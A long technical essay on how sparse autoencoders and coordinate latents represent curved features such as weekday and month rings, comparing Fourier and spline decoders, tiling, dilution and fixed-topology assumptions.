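Another way to specify a spline is to choose the points it must pass through. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted periodic cubic splines through the centroids of weekdays and months, and open splines through those of letters and ages. A dictionary has no concept labels from which to compute such centroids, so it would have to learn the control vectors along with its other parameters.

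A series can also describe a curve whose position runs over an interval, with the Chebyshev polynomials cos(k arccos x), for x between −1 and 1, replacing the harmonics. Powers of x are a poor substitute. Wright and colleagues note that a polynomial of degree n and ordinary size typically has coefficients of order 2ⁿ when written in powers of x, which makes calculations unstable unless n is small. Adding a linear term wt to one harmonic gives a helix, which researchers have fitted to language models' representations of numbers.

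### Where the two decoders differ

Changing one control vector of a cubic spline alters only four pieces of the curve, or a third of the circle if there are twelve pieces. Changing one Fourier vector alters the curve almost everywhere. If some positions are much more common than others, correcting errors at the common positions adjusts all the Fourier vectors and can disturb the curve at rare positions. A spline largely avoids this problem, but the reconstruction error can't train a control vector whose bump covers no data.

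The difference is visible even when both curves pass exactly through the vectors for all seven days. If Wednesday's vector moves by one unit and the other six stay fixed, the point halfway to Thursday moves by 0.64 units on a Fourier curve with three harmonics and by 0.60 on a periodic cubic spline. On the opposite side of the week, halfway between Saturday and Sunday, the Fourier curve moves by 0.14 units and the spline by 0.02.

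Sharp bends are also harder to fit with a Fourier series. Wright and colleagues bound the largest error left after K harmonics. If the curve has a corner, where its slope jumps, the bound halves when K doubles. If the first three derivatives exist and only the third jumps, as on a cubic spline, doubling K cuts the bound by a factor of eight. For the smoothest curves, each extra harmonic reduces the bound by a constant factor. A spline can instead have knots closer together near a bend, and three knots at the same point allow a true corner.

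Both decoders permit a penalty on bending. For the Fourier decoder, the total squared second derivative has a simple form:

∫ ‖γ″(t)‖² dt = π Σ k⁴(‖uₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²)

A vector in the third harmonic is therefore penalised 81 times as much as one of the same length in the first. The penalty also shrinks the first harmonic, which is undesirable if the ring is a circle. Penalising γ‴ + γ′ instead changes the factor from k⁴ to k²(k² − 1)², which is 0 for the first harmonic, 36 for the second and 576 for the third. For a spline, the usual equivalent is a penalty on ‖qⱼ₋₁ − 2qⱼ + qⱼ₊₁‖², the squared second difference between neighbouring control vectors. All these penalties need a fixed scale for γ, because training could otherwise reduce them by shrinking the curve and raising the strengths.

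A spline decoder takes less computation than a Fourier decoder when the curve is long and has local detail. A spline with 24 control vectors uses only four of them for each active latent, while a Fourier decoder with twelve harmonics uses all 25 of its vectors. With one or two harmonics, the Fourier decoder still uses all its vectors, but it stores only three or five, compared with the spline's 24, so it is more efficient for a smooth ring.

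### One harmonic covers a plane

With K = 1 and no offset, a circle latent contributes

aγ(t) = a(u cos t + v sin t)

If we set x = a cos t and y = a sin t, this becomes xu + yv, so the latent is an ordinary two-dimensional subspace latent in polar coordinates, as with the flat circle earlier.

This holds even if u and v have different lengths or are not perpendicular. The decoder curve is then an ellipse around the origin, and the rays from the origin through it still cover its whole plane. In terms of x and y, the sparsity penalty λa is λ√(x² + y²), a standard penalty for switching a pair of coefficients on or off together.

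The amplitude-and-phase model of films described earlier is a dictionary of this kind. In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, Cadieu and Olshausen trained 400 such latents on 20-by-20-pixel patches. They used polar coordinates for two reasons. First, in ordinary sparse models of images, the coefficients of neighbouring patterns tend to have a joint distribution that is symmetric around zero in every direction, so a length and an angle describe it better than two separate numbers. Second, a coefficient behaves over time like a slowly varying amplitude multiplied by a faster oscillation.

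The polar form made the next stage of the model simpler. A second layer of 100 units described the change in all the phases from one frame to the next as a weighted sum of learned patterns. Whatever the image contained, some of these patterns moved all of it in one direction, and others stretched or warped part of it. The two coordinate systems can give equally good reconstructions but differ in how easily a later model can use them.

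### Offsets and higher harmonics

An offset outside the plane makes the latent different from a subspace. Let p, u and v be perpendicular unit vectors. In these axes, a(p + u cos t + v sin t) has coordinates

(a, a cos t, a sin t)

These points form the surface of a cone. A three-dimensional subspace latent can also produce the points inside and outside the cone. The coordinate latent cannot produce (1, 0, 0), which would mean the concept is present with no position. Adding the contributions at two opposite positions, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), gives (2, 0, 0), which is also off the cone. A flat latent for p and a plane latent for the ring could together represent all these points, but they would need three numbers and two active latents.

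An offset within the plane is less useful. If it is shorter than the radius of a circular ring, the origin stays inside the ring and the rays still cover the whole plane. If it is longer, the latent covers only a wedge. With a radius of one and an offset of length two, the wedge extends 30 degrees either side of the offset, and every ray inside it crosses the ring twice. The two positions on each ray give the same direction, so no encoder can distinguish them given only the activation vector.

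In *Spectral Compressive Sensing with Polar Interpolation*, Fyhn, Dadkhahi and Duarte (2013) used small cones of this type to estimate the frequencies of a few pure tones. They used the same arcs that continuous basis pursuit uses for shifted waveforms. Requiring the answer to lie exactly on a cone makes the problem non-convex, so they also allowed points inside the cone and then stretched the answer back to the surface.

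In tests without noise, the precision of the methods that used arcs levelled off at the error of the arc approximation. A decoder with too few harmonics would similarly leave an error in the position that more data could not remove. With noise, these methods were the most precise of those tested. Fyhn and colleagues reduced average computing time on noisy signals from 40 seconds to 1.4 seconds by first finding the best points on a coarse grid, then fitting arcs only around them. The same two steps could speed up a search for positions in a dictionary.

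A second harmonic bends the surface even without an offset. Using x and y as before, the four coefficients of a decoder with K = 2 are

x, y, (x² − y²)/√(x² + y²), 2xy/√(x² + y²)

The last two coefficients are not linear functions of x and y. At strength 1, the positions 0 and 90 degrees give (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), which add up to (1, 1, 0, 0). This sum is not on the surface, because the only point there with x = y = 1 has strength 1.41 and position 45 degrees, and its coefficients are (1, 1, 0, 1.41). As strength and position vary, the coefficients therefore trace a curved cone in four-dimensional space.

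The extra harmonics matter if they account for much of a ring's variation. In the ring for line orientation described earlier, they accounted for 41%. Fel and colleagues compared that result with a null baseline, because enough harmonics can describe any closed curve.

### Two angles

A torus latent has two angles, α and β. The simplest decoder adds two circles:

γ(α, β) = f(α) + g(β)

If f and g are Fourier series with K harmonics each and a shared offset, the decoder has 4K + 1 vectors. A fuller decoder also includes the product of every term in α with every term in β. With one harmonic each, this adds vectors for cos α cos β, cos α sin β, sin α cos β and sin α sin β. For K harmonics each, the total is (2K + 1)² vectors, which is 9 instead of 5 for K = 1 and 49 instead of 13 for K = 3.

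At strength a, the torus latent contributes af(α) + ag(β), which two separate circle latents can also contribute if both have strength a. The torus latent needs one strength instead of two and has a lower penalty. If f and g are perpendicular and have length one, their sum has length 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λa for a torus latent scaled to length one and 2λa for the two circle latents. But the torus latent cannot switch off one circle alone, so if a text mentions the time of day and no date, the latent still has to encode a time of year.

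Products matter when one angle changes the effect of the other. On a doughnut with points ((2 + cos β) cos α, (2 + cos β) sin α, sin β), the circle that α traces has radius 3 at β = 0 and radius 1 at β = 180 degrees. Two circle latents of fixed strength cannot reproduce this, since the contribution for α would be the same at every β. A simple test uses four vectors, from two values of each angle:

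γ(α₁, β₁) − γ(α₁, β₂) − γ(α₂, β₁) + γ(α₂, β₂)

For a sum of circles, the result is always zero. For the doughnut, it is (4, 0, 0) when each angle takes the values 0 and 180 degrees.

However, a non-zero result does not always require a torus. A single circle latent can represent a circle with angle α + β, which also contains products because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The angles on a torus can also be chosen in more than one way, though not freely, so products that appear with one pair of angles may disappear with another.

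A spline on a torus has one control vector for each pair of bumps. With twelve bumps per angle, it stores 144 vectors and uses 16 of them to decode each position. Wurgaft and colleagues used a different spline for a cylinder, which has one angle and one straight coordinate. They assigned ordinary words to the points of a 9 by 9 grid that wrapped around in one direction, and gave Llama 3.1 8B long random walks between neighbouring words. They then fitted the smoothest surface through the centroids, using the known grid coordinates. To make the surface join up around the cylinder, they added copies of every point with its angle shifted by one full turn in each direction.

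### What seven days or twelve months can fix

The vectors for the seven days can determine at most seven coefficient vectors in a Fourier series. If the days are placed at equal steps around the circle, with t = 2πj/7 for j from 0 to 6, a series with a constant and three harmonics has exactly seven coefficient vectors, and only one choice of them gives a curve through all seven days. A fourth harmonic adds nothing at these positions because 4t = 2πj − 3t, so cos 4t = cos 3t and sin 4t = −sin 3t on every day. Wright and colleagues describe the general rule, called aliasing, in which different waves take the same values at the sampled points.

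| Harmonic | At the seven days | At the twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | New | New |
| 4 | Same as 3, with the sine reversed | New |
| 5 | Same as 2, with the sine reversed | New |
| 6 | Same as 1, with the sine reversed | Cosine alternates between 1 and −1, and sine is always 0 |
| 7 | Same as the constant, with sine 0 | Same as 5, with the sine reversed |

Many different curves therefore fit the days equally well. Adding any vector times (sin 4t + sin 3t) to a curve leaves all seven days unchanged but moves the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday by 1.95 times that vector's length. Choosing one curve requires an assumption of smoothness, such as leaving out the fourth harmonic or penalising bends.

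If gradient descent makes the choice, the result is less natural. With K = 4 and all positions exactly on the days, the gradients for u₃ and u₄ are identical, and those for v₃ and v₄ are opposite. If the vectors start at zero, training splits the variation equally between the third and fourth harmonics, although the third alone would be enough. Real data would do little to correct this, because the gaps between weekdays are empty in ordinary text.

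The twelve months are slightly different because twelve is even. A constant and five harmonics give eleven coefficient vectors, and the coefficient of cos 6t is the twelfth. sin 6t is zero at every month, so adding a vector times sin 6t leaves the months in place but moves each midpoint between months by the full length of that vector. Wright and colleagues set the coefficient of sin 6t to zero by convention, and stress that this convention depends on the sampled positions. If the zero point moved by half a month, cos 6t would be zero at every month and the sine term would be needed instead.

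A Fourier series with a constant and three harmonics can pass through any seven vectors in any order, so a perfect fit through the seven days of the week is no evidence that the network arranges them in a ring. With a constant and only one harmonic, the decoder has just three coefficient vectors to fit all seven days, so a close fit is evidence that the days lie near an ellipse in a plane.

### Working decoders in other fields

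*Knowledge as Orbit* tests the sampling limit on video. It represents each position in a cycle of X images as a number of rotation steps applied to a starting vector. The vector consists of pairs of numbers, and each step rotates the pair for harmonic k by k/X of a full turn, so every pair returns to its starting value after X steps. The rotating pairs correspond to the harmonics in a Fourier decoder, but a flexible neural network replaces the weighted sum.

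A model trained on every other frame of looping clips could use harmonics that those frames did not determine. On the frames in between, it scored 10 to 18 decibels, worse than copying the nearest training frame. Removing these harmonics raised the score by 9 to 22 decibels, reducing squared error by a factor of 8 to 160. On a nearly still clip, this made the unseen frames as accurate as the training frames.

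No such fix was available for unrelated images. When training left out 16 of the 32 positions, those positions decoded to blurs that scored 40 decibels below the trained ones. Smooth harmonics help between samples only if the content also changes smoothly there, which is doubtful for weekdays.

Exact closure also depended on whole-number harmonics. On seven clips made to loop perfectly, the mean difference between the rotation model's first frame and its frame at the wrap-around point never exceeded 0.0000003 of the brightness range. For a standard video model with non-periodic waves, the difference was always at least 0.015, a visible jump. Changing that model's waves to whole-number harmonics removed the jump, though its images remained less accurate than the rotation model's.

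A decoder from cell biology is closer to the formula above. *Coupling cellular trajectories and RNA kinetics on continuous expression manifolds with ManifoldVelo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates where single cells are in the cycle of growth and division. The data give the amounts of each gene's RNA before and after splicing, an editing step. For two sets of mouse cells and one of human cells, the encoder outputs a normalised pair, and the decoder is a Fourier series with two harmonics. An exponential then keeps the predicted amounts positive, so their logarithms follow the two-harmonic curve, while the amounts themselves can have sharper peaks.

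On one mouse sample, the mean error in position was 3.8% of a cycle, compared with 7.1% for an earlier method called VeloCycle. On the human cells, the error was 11.5%, compared with 12.6% for VeloCycle. On the other mouse sample, VeloCycle was better, with an error of 3.3% compared with 5.3%.

Zhou and colleagues configured ManifoldVelo differently for simulated cycles in which genes peak several times. This version starts from a rough circular order of the cells and learns to stretch or compress the intervals between them. The intervals stay positive and add up to one full turn, so the order cannot change. A neural network with two hidden layers then decodes the sine and cosine of the adjusted position. The errors were 0.6% and 7.4% on two simulations, compared with 18.0% and 14.2% for VeloCycle with six harmonics. On a smooth simulated cycle, VeloCycle with two harmonics had an error of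 0.4%, compared with 1.4% for ManifoldVelo. These results fit the expected advantage of a short series on smooth curves, but the methods also differ in their encoders and losses, so the decoders may not fully explain the differences in error.

The adjustable intervals are an example of how speed along the curve affects the number of harmonics. The curve u cos t + v sin t traces an ellipse with one harmonic. If u and v are perpendicular but differ in length, equal steps in t cover unequal lengths of the ellipse. Making those lengths exactly equal would take infinitely many harmonics. A dictionary can avoid the extra harmonics if its encoder and decoder learn the speed during training and the positions are relabelled afterwards.

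## The same curve represented by flat latents

Flat latents can also reconstruct a curve, because their fixed directions can add up to vectors that no single direction can reach. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In subspace capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point and spans the space that contains the curve. In tiling, many latents each cover a short stretch of the curve. In dilution, several overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. They call the clean form of tiling "shattering" and treat dilution as a second form of tiling.

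### A worked circle

Suppose the data lie evenly on a unit circle, N flat latents point in evenly spaced directions in its plane, and only one latent can be active at a time. If the nearest direction is an angle φ away from a data point, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. The angle φ ranges evenly from −π/N to π/N, so the mean squared error is

1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

For large N, the error is about π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of latents cuts it to a quarter. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes 58 latents.

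If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Two directions are not enough, because strengths cannot be negative and the sums would only cover the wedge between them. For a point at an angle φ from one latent toward the next, the two strengths are sin(120° − φ)/sin 120° and sin φ/sin 120°. At 30 degrees they are 1.15 and 0.58. If the concept is only half as present, both strengths halve, so neither gives the position by itself. The position is determined by which two latents are active and the ratio of their strengths.

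| Latents | Mean squared error with one active | Mean total strength for exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 flat | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 4 flat | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 7 flat | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| 24 flat | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 1 coordinate | 0 | 1 |

The coordinate latent reconstructs the circle exactly and outputs the angle directly. Its decoder stores two vectors, while an exact reconstruction with flat latents needs at least three. The gap widens for curves that bend through more dimensions. If a curve surrounds the origin in five dimensions, reconstructing it exactly takes at least six flat latents, with up to five active at once.

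The last column of the table shows why training may add latents that reconstruction doesn't need. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per unit of strength, the total penalty for exact reconstruction is 0.127 with four latents and 0.101 with 24, so tiling lowers the penalty even though four latents already leave no error.

Dilution can arise because latents can represent the same point in many ways. With 24 latents, the point (1, 0) is the latent at 0 degrees with strength 1, or the latents at 15 and −15 degrees with strength 0.52 each, or any mixture of these. The total strength is 1 for the single latent and 1.04 for the pair, so a penalty on total strength only slightly favours the single latent. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and if k is larger than the data require, nothing in its loss discourages the mixture.

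If the data contain only seven points, seven flat latents can represent them exactly, with one active at a time. Real weekdays come close to this case, and one view of the months similarly treats their ring as several correlated flat features. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues saw from adding a clock time was 6.3 degrees from the day's average. Even at that distance, a flat latent pointing at the average would leave a squared error of only 0.012 on a unit ring.

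The decoder directions of seven flat latents still contain the order of the days, even though the latents don't output it. If the directions are evenly spaced on a ring, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. A coordinate latent may not save any decoder parameters here, since a Fourier curve through seven arbitrary vectors needs seven coefficient vectors.

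### How many latents one shape can absorb

If finer tiling keeps reducing the loss, a large SAE might use its extra latents on common curves and miss rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* by training ReLU SAEs, with a penalty on total strength, to reconstruct points on a unit circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents. This agrees with the calculation above.

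Their allocation model treats training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to assign to each feature i:

total loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which feature i is present, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature with nᵢ latents. Under the model's assumptions, each latent is used for only one feature, and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, and the best choice is to cover the N most common features.

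Curved features change this result if their loss falls gradually as they get more latents. Suppose the features are ranked from most to least common, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+α) and L(n) proportional to 1/n^β. Adding a latent for feature i then reduces the total loss by an amount proportional to pᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β). At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every feature, so nᵢ is proportional to 1/i^((1+α)/(1+β)).

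When β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features with at least one latent grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features, and the most common feature takes up about a third of the dictionary. When β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to N.

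Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents went to the one curved feature.

A circle should not behave this way, because its tiling error falls as 1/N² (β = 2). On a shape with D intrinsic dimensions, the spacing between N latents shrinks as 1/N^(1/D), so the squared error falls as 1/N^(2/D), much more slowly when D is large. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. This figure includes the sparsity penalty, which never falls to zero and so flattens the slope. An SAE might therefore use dozens of latents on a weekday ring, but the extreme outcome in the simulation would require a shape with many more intrinsic dimensions.

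The value of α for real features is unknown. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative and the problem milder. They also caution that tiling itself distorts these frequencies.

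Heavy tiling should leave many decoder directions nearly parallel. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine close to 1. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they checked closely, the neighbours of these latents never fired. This is evidence only against very fine tiling. On a flat circle centred on the origin, neighbours reach a cosine of 0.97 when there are about 26 latents, so the cosines in a ring tiled with seven or twelve would be lower.

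### When strength varies

The strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from data in which feature strength varies. When Michaud and colleagues sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions the shape spans. For a circle, that is four latents, probably one for each direction along two axes. At that point the SAEs had captured the subspace and stopped tiling the shape. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because real features vary in strength.

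A fixed threshold may explain the change, because it allows narrow stretches at only one strength. To tile a circle, a latent has to be active only near its own direction. A latent whose threshold makes it active within 15 degrees at strength 1 is active within 61 degrees at strength 2 and is never active at strength 0.5.

Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, both of which use fixed thresholds. A TopK SAE instead keeps the latents with the largest readings. If its encoder offsets are zero, doubling the activation vector doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so the SAE could tile a circle at every strength. TopK SAEs may therefore not show this plateau.

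### Capture and dilution in trained dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues say that a group of at most k latents captures a curve if it reconstructs every point on the curve to within a chosen error, using the strengths that the SAE itself assigns. They prove that a dictionary with low reconstruction error captures the curve if k of its directions span the curve's k-dimensional space and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane.

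The proof assumes an idealised search for the strengths and allows them to be negative. Ordinary SAEs cannot meet the condition for a circle around the origin, because they need three directions in the plane, and two of any three have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore shows what a suitable dictionary would make possible, but not that training will find one.

Bhalla and colleagues used a synthetic benchmark to test what SAE training actually finds. The benchmark has 48 shapes, six variants of each of the eight types mentioned earlier. Each shape occupies a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each activation vector is the sum of points on four shapes plus a little noise. All shapes have the same average size, so none dominates the loss by being larger. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these vectors, allowing between 3 and 25 active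 latents.

The outcome depended on this budget. When it was small, the SAEs split each shape among latents that they also used for other shapes. At intermediate budgets, compact groups of latents spanned the subspaces. At large budgets, many redundant latents were active at each point, and individual latents became less specific. Capture is therefore the middle case when the outcomes are ordered by budget. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which summarizes the same research, instead places dilution in the middle because in dilution the latents are partly shared between points.

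The best budget for active latents is less clear. The capture score peaked near four, but the latents formed the cleanest groups at 8 to 16. Each shape spans one to four dimensions, and four shapes together need about ten coefficients, which falls within the higher range. In a real network, the number of active shapes is unknown and may change from token to token, so a fixed budget will be too small for some inputs and too large for others.

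Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each of several known concepts, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of the concept's variation the group reconstructed. This amount kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept spans, then levelled off. They conclude that these SAEs dilute the curves.

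The latents still respond to recognisable values. On sentences about temperature, one fires at the cold end and another at the hot end. For weekdays, different latents are most active in different regions around the ring. TopK SAEs divide the space mainly by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength divide it along flat boundaries, as expected from their encoders.

The latents for years are less like tiles. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. If the vector for a year were exactly a decade part plus a digit part, ten digit latents and 20 decade latents could represent 200 years with two active at a time, whereas one latent per year would require 200 latents. A digit latent covers many separate points along the curve of years, so "one latent per stretch" describes only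 part of what these SAEs learned.

The flat latents also show the repeating digit, which a single coordinate latent could hide. If that latent's position ran from the first year to the last, its decoder would have to follow 20 cycles over 200 years. Two coordinate latents, one for the decade and one for the digit, would match the flat latents more closely.

Tiling and dilution may help explain why separately trained SAEs learn different latents. On the unit circle, rotating all 24 directions by 7 degrees gives a different set of latents with exactly the same mean error. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched only weakly between SAEs on Llama. But the latents' responses to points on one known shape matched strongly, so the shape was more stable across SAEs than the latents that described it.

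Adding latents does not quickly remove the effects of curvature. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Wider dictionaries generally helped less in layers with more curved activations. The team also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic shapes in which curvature and intrinsic dimension varied independently, because the two rise and fall together in real layers.

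Among the synthetic shapes with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. All 150 shapes had at least four intrinsic dimensions, so the result is more relevant to the combined geometry of a layer than to a single circular concept.

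### Blocks keep the subspace together

Block-sparse featurizers are an intermediate design, because a block keeps the subspace in one unit but imposes no curve inside it. Fel and colleagues argue that a budget on individual latents should produce tiling, because representing a point faithfully in a b-dimensional subspace uses b active latents, while approximating it roughly with the nearest tile uses one. A block counts as one unit however many of its directions it uses, so tiling no longer saves any of the budget.

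In InceptionV1, neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations of a curved line, while the block described earlier stays active at every orientation. Fel and colleagues also trained blocks on DINOv3, a larger image model. The average block effectively used between two and four directions, even when they allowed 16.

A block's coefficients locate the activation, but rotating the coefficients and the directions together leaves the output unchanged, so no single coefficient has a fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore run a principal component analysis on each block's contributions and read the coefficients along the main axes of variation. To move through the curved cloud of points inside a block of an image generator, they had to fit a grid to the cloud after training. A coordinate latent would learn the map from coordinates to points along with the rest of the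 dictionary.

Blocks do not guarantee that strength means presence and location means value. In renderings of 3D models under a moving sun, the length of one DINOv3 block followed the amount of sunlight, so its strength encoded the value. Other blocks may represent a kind of object with no obvious scale, such as a group in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* that responds to baseball gloves. These results come from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit for language if applied directly.

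### The case for flat latents

Flat latents have a simple decoder. Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that straight lines are about the simplest building blocks and are easy to compute with. If a later layer takes a weighted sum w·x of the activation vector, latent i contributes zᵢ(w·Dᵢ). The factor w·Dᵢ is the same on every input, so a researcher can calculate it once. A coordinate latent contributes a(w·γ(t)), where w·γ(t) depends on the position t.

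Flat codes are also simpler to average, because the average of many codes decodes to the average of their reconstructions. Averaging positions can give a badly wrong result. For example, 350 and 10 degrees average to 180, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

The difference is smaller than it looks, however, because a Fourier decoder is linear in the numbers a, a cos kt and a sin kt, so one can average those or calculate their effect on a later layer in the same way. A coordinate latent adds a restriction on which combinations of these numbers can occur.

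Editing flat latents is easiest when each value has its own latent. To change Wednesday to Thursday, a researcher sets the Wednesday latent to zero and moves its strength to the Thursday latent. Raising Thursday without lowering Wednesday works less well because, on a unit ring, adding both days at full strength gives a vector of length 1.80 that points halfway between them and ends far outside the ring. In a diluted representation, the edit has to change several latents in the right proportions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with a single latent is often unreliable.

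Evidence that a curve affects behaviour does not by itself favour a coordinate latent. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations along straight lines between the centroids of neighbouring values, and the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. Two flat latents pointing at the centroids can produce every point on such a line. For evenly spaced weekdays, the line's midpoint lies at 0.90 of the ring's radius, so the edit passes inside the ring. The experiment shows that moving between values has an effect, but it doesn't test whether following the arc would work better.

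Flat latents also don't require researchers to choose a shape before training. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama vary in both hue and lightness, and they describe its geographical coordinates as a branching hierarchy. A circle or an interval would fit neither, while flat latents can cover both without changing the dictionary. After training, a researcher can group the latents and propose a shape. The SAE doesn't do this itself, and dilution makes it harder because the latents in a group are neither always active together nor fully mutually exclusive.

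## What a fixed topology assumes

Training can bend and stretch a coordinate latent's decoder curve, but it cannot join the ends of an interval or cut a circle open. It therefore cannot change the designer's choice of topology, which assumes five things about the network's activations.

### The five premises

A fixed topology assumes that the values form a single feature, which may not be true of years. Bhalla and colleagues found flat latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. Suppose each decade and each last digit adds its own unit vector, all perpendicular to one another. Then 1909 and 1919 differ only in the decade and are 1.41 apart, while 1909 and 1910 differ in both parts and are 2 apart. An interval latent in calendar order would place 1909 next to 1910 and ten steps from 1919, even though its vector is closer to that of 1919.

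The topology also has to match how the values connect. Ages run from young to old, so a circle would wrongly place the oldest people next to the youngest. Llama's colour representations fit none of the usual choices because they lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness up its side. Adding a height to a circle for hue gives a cylinder, which is open at the bottom. To close it into a bowl, every angle at the lowest height has to decode to the same vector.

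A fixed topology also assumes that positions between the observed values mean something, and accurate reconstruction is no evidence for this. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder on simulated collisions that produce three particles, leaving out every collision in which the squared mass of one pair of particles fell within 10% of a chosen value. The network reconstructed the omitted collisions about as accurately as the others, because it had learned to interpolate across the gap. Testing the assumption for weekdays requires inputs that might fall between two days.

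A fixed topology also assumes that strength and position vary independently. This fails if cold and hot point in opposite directions from the origin, with mild temperatures in between. A circle latent gives cold and hot opposite positions, but a mild temperature has almost no strength, so it looks like no temperature. Uncertainty can have a similar effect if a network averages the vectors of two days when either could be meant. On a unit ring, an even mixture of Monday and Tuesday has length 0.90, and one of Monday and Thursday has length 0.22. The strength would then depend on how far apart the two days are, even though a day is certainly present.

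The remaining assumption is that each input has one value for the concept, which fails for a sentence about moving a meeting from Monday to Thursday because it mentions two days.

### Two days at once

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a unit circle with Monday at zero, and an activation vector contains both Monday and Thursday at strength 1. Monday is (1, 0), Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43), and their sum is (0.10, 0.43). The sum has length 0.45 and an angle of 77°, halfway between Tuesday (51°) and Wednesday (103°). The latent therefore has a weak value between two days that are not in the text. On a similar ring of months, January and July would cancel and the latent would be inactive.

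Flat latents do no better if all the day vectors lie in one plane. Monday and Thursday at strength 1 each give the same vector as Tuesday and Wednesday at about 0.25 each. If Monday and Thursday are the correct pair, a penalty on total strength favours the wrong pair, because its total is about 0.5 rather than 2.

Separating the days requires vectors that span more than a plane. Suppose every day vector also has a component of length 1 along a shared third direction. The sum of Monday and Thursday then has a component of 2 in that direction, so the strengths of any exact combination must add up to 2. This rules out Tuesday and Wednesday alone, but Tuesday at 0.64, Wednesday at 0.64 and Saturday at 0.71 also add up to the same vector. A limit of two active latents excludes this combination, but a penalty on total strength does not, because the total is the same as for Monday and Thursday.

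A second harmonic removes the ambiguity completely. Let the vector for a day at angle t be (cos t, sin t, r cos 2t, r sin 2t), with r above zero, and let t₁ and t₂ be the angles of the two days present. Consider the function

(1 − cos(t − t₁))(1 − cos(t − t₂))

This product is zero at the two days present and positive at the other five. When multiplied out, it contains only a constant and two harmonics, so some weighted sum of the vector's four entries equals 1 for each day present and less than 1 for every other day. That weighted sum is 2 for the activation vector, so any combination that reproduces the vector exactly but includes a wrong day needs a total strength above 2. The correct pair needs only 2, so it is always the exact combination with the lowest total strength.

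Even with the extra dimensions, a single coordinate latent can't represent both days. With r = 0.5, its best position is within 2 degrees of either Monday or Thursday, and about 80% of the vector's squared length remains unexplained. A second latent with the same curve could represent the other day, but training is unlikely to produce a duplicate unless such inputs are common. The problem disappears if the network stores the old and new dates of the meeting in separate subspaces, because each ring then has one value.

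### An interval latent on a circle

An interval latent fitted to a circle has to cut it somewhere, and its value jumps at the cut, like the drop from 360 to 0 degrees described earlier. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) argues that representations with such a jump can be harder for a network to fit.

Batson and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one latent number on equally spaced points of a unit circle. As the input goes round the circle, the encoder's output rises across its range, then returns to its starting value over a short arc. Inputs on that arc share latent values with points elsewhere on the circle, so the network reconstructs them in the wrong places. The worst error was about 1,000 times the error at a typical point.

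With evenly spaced points, the seam's location depended on the random course of training. When Batson and colleagues made the points scarce in one part of the circle, the seam moved there, because large errors on rare inputs add little to the average loss. An interval latent for the time of day might therefore have its seam at the hour people write about least. Its large errors there could lead the dictionary to use an extra flat latent for those inputs, and a researcher might mistake that latent for a separate concept.

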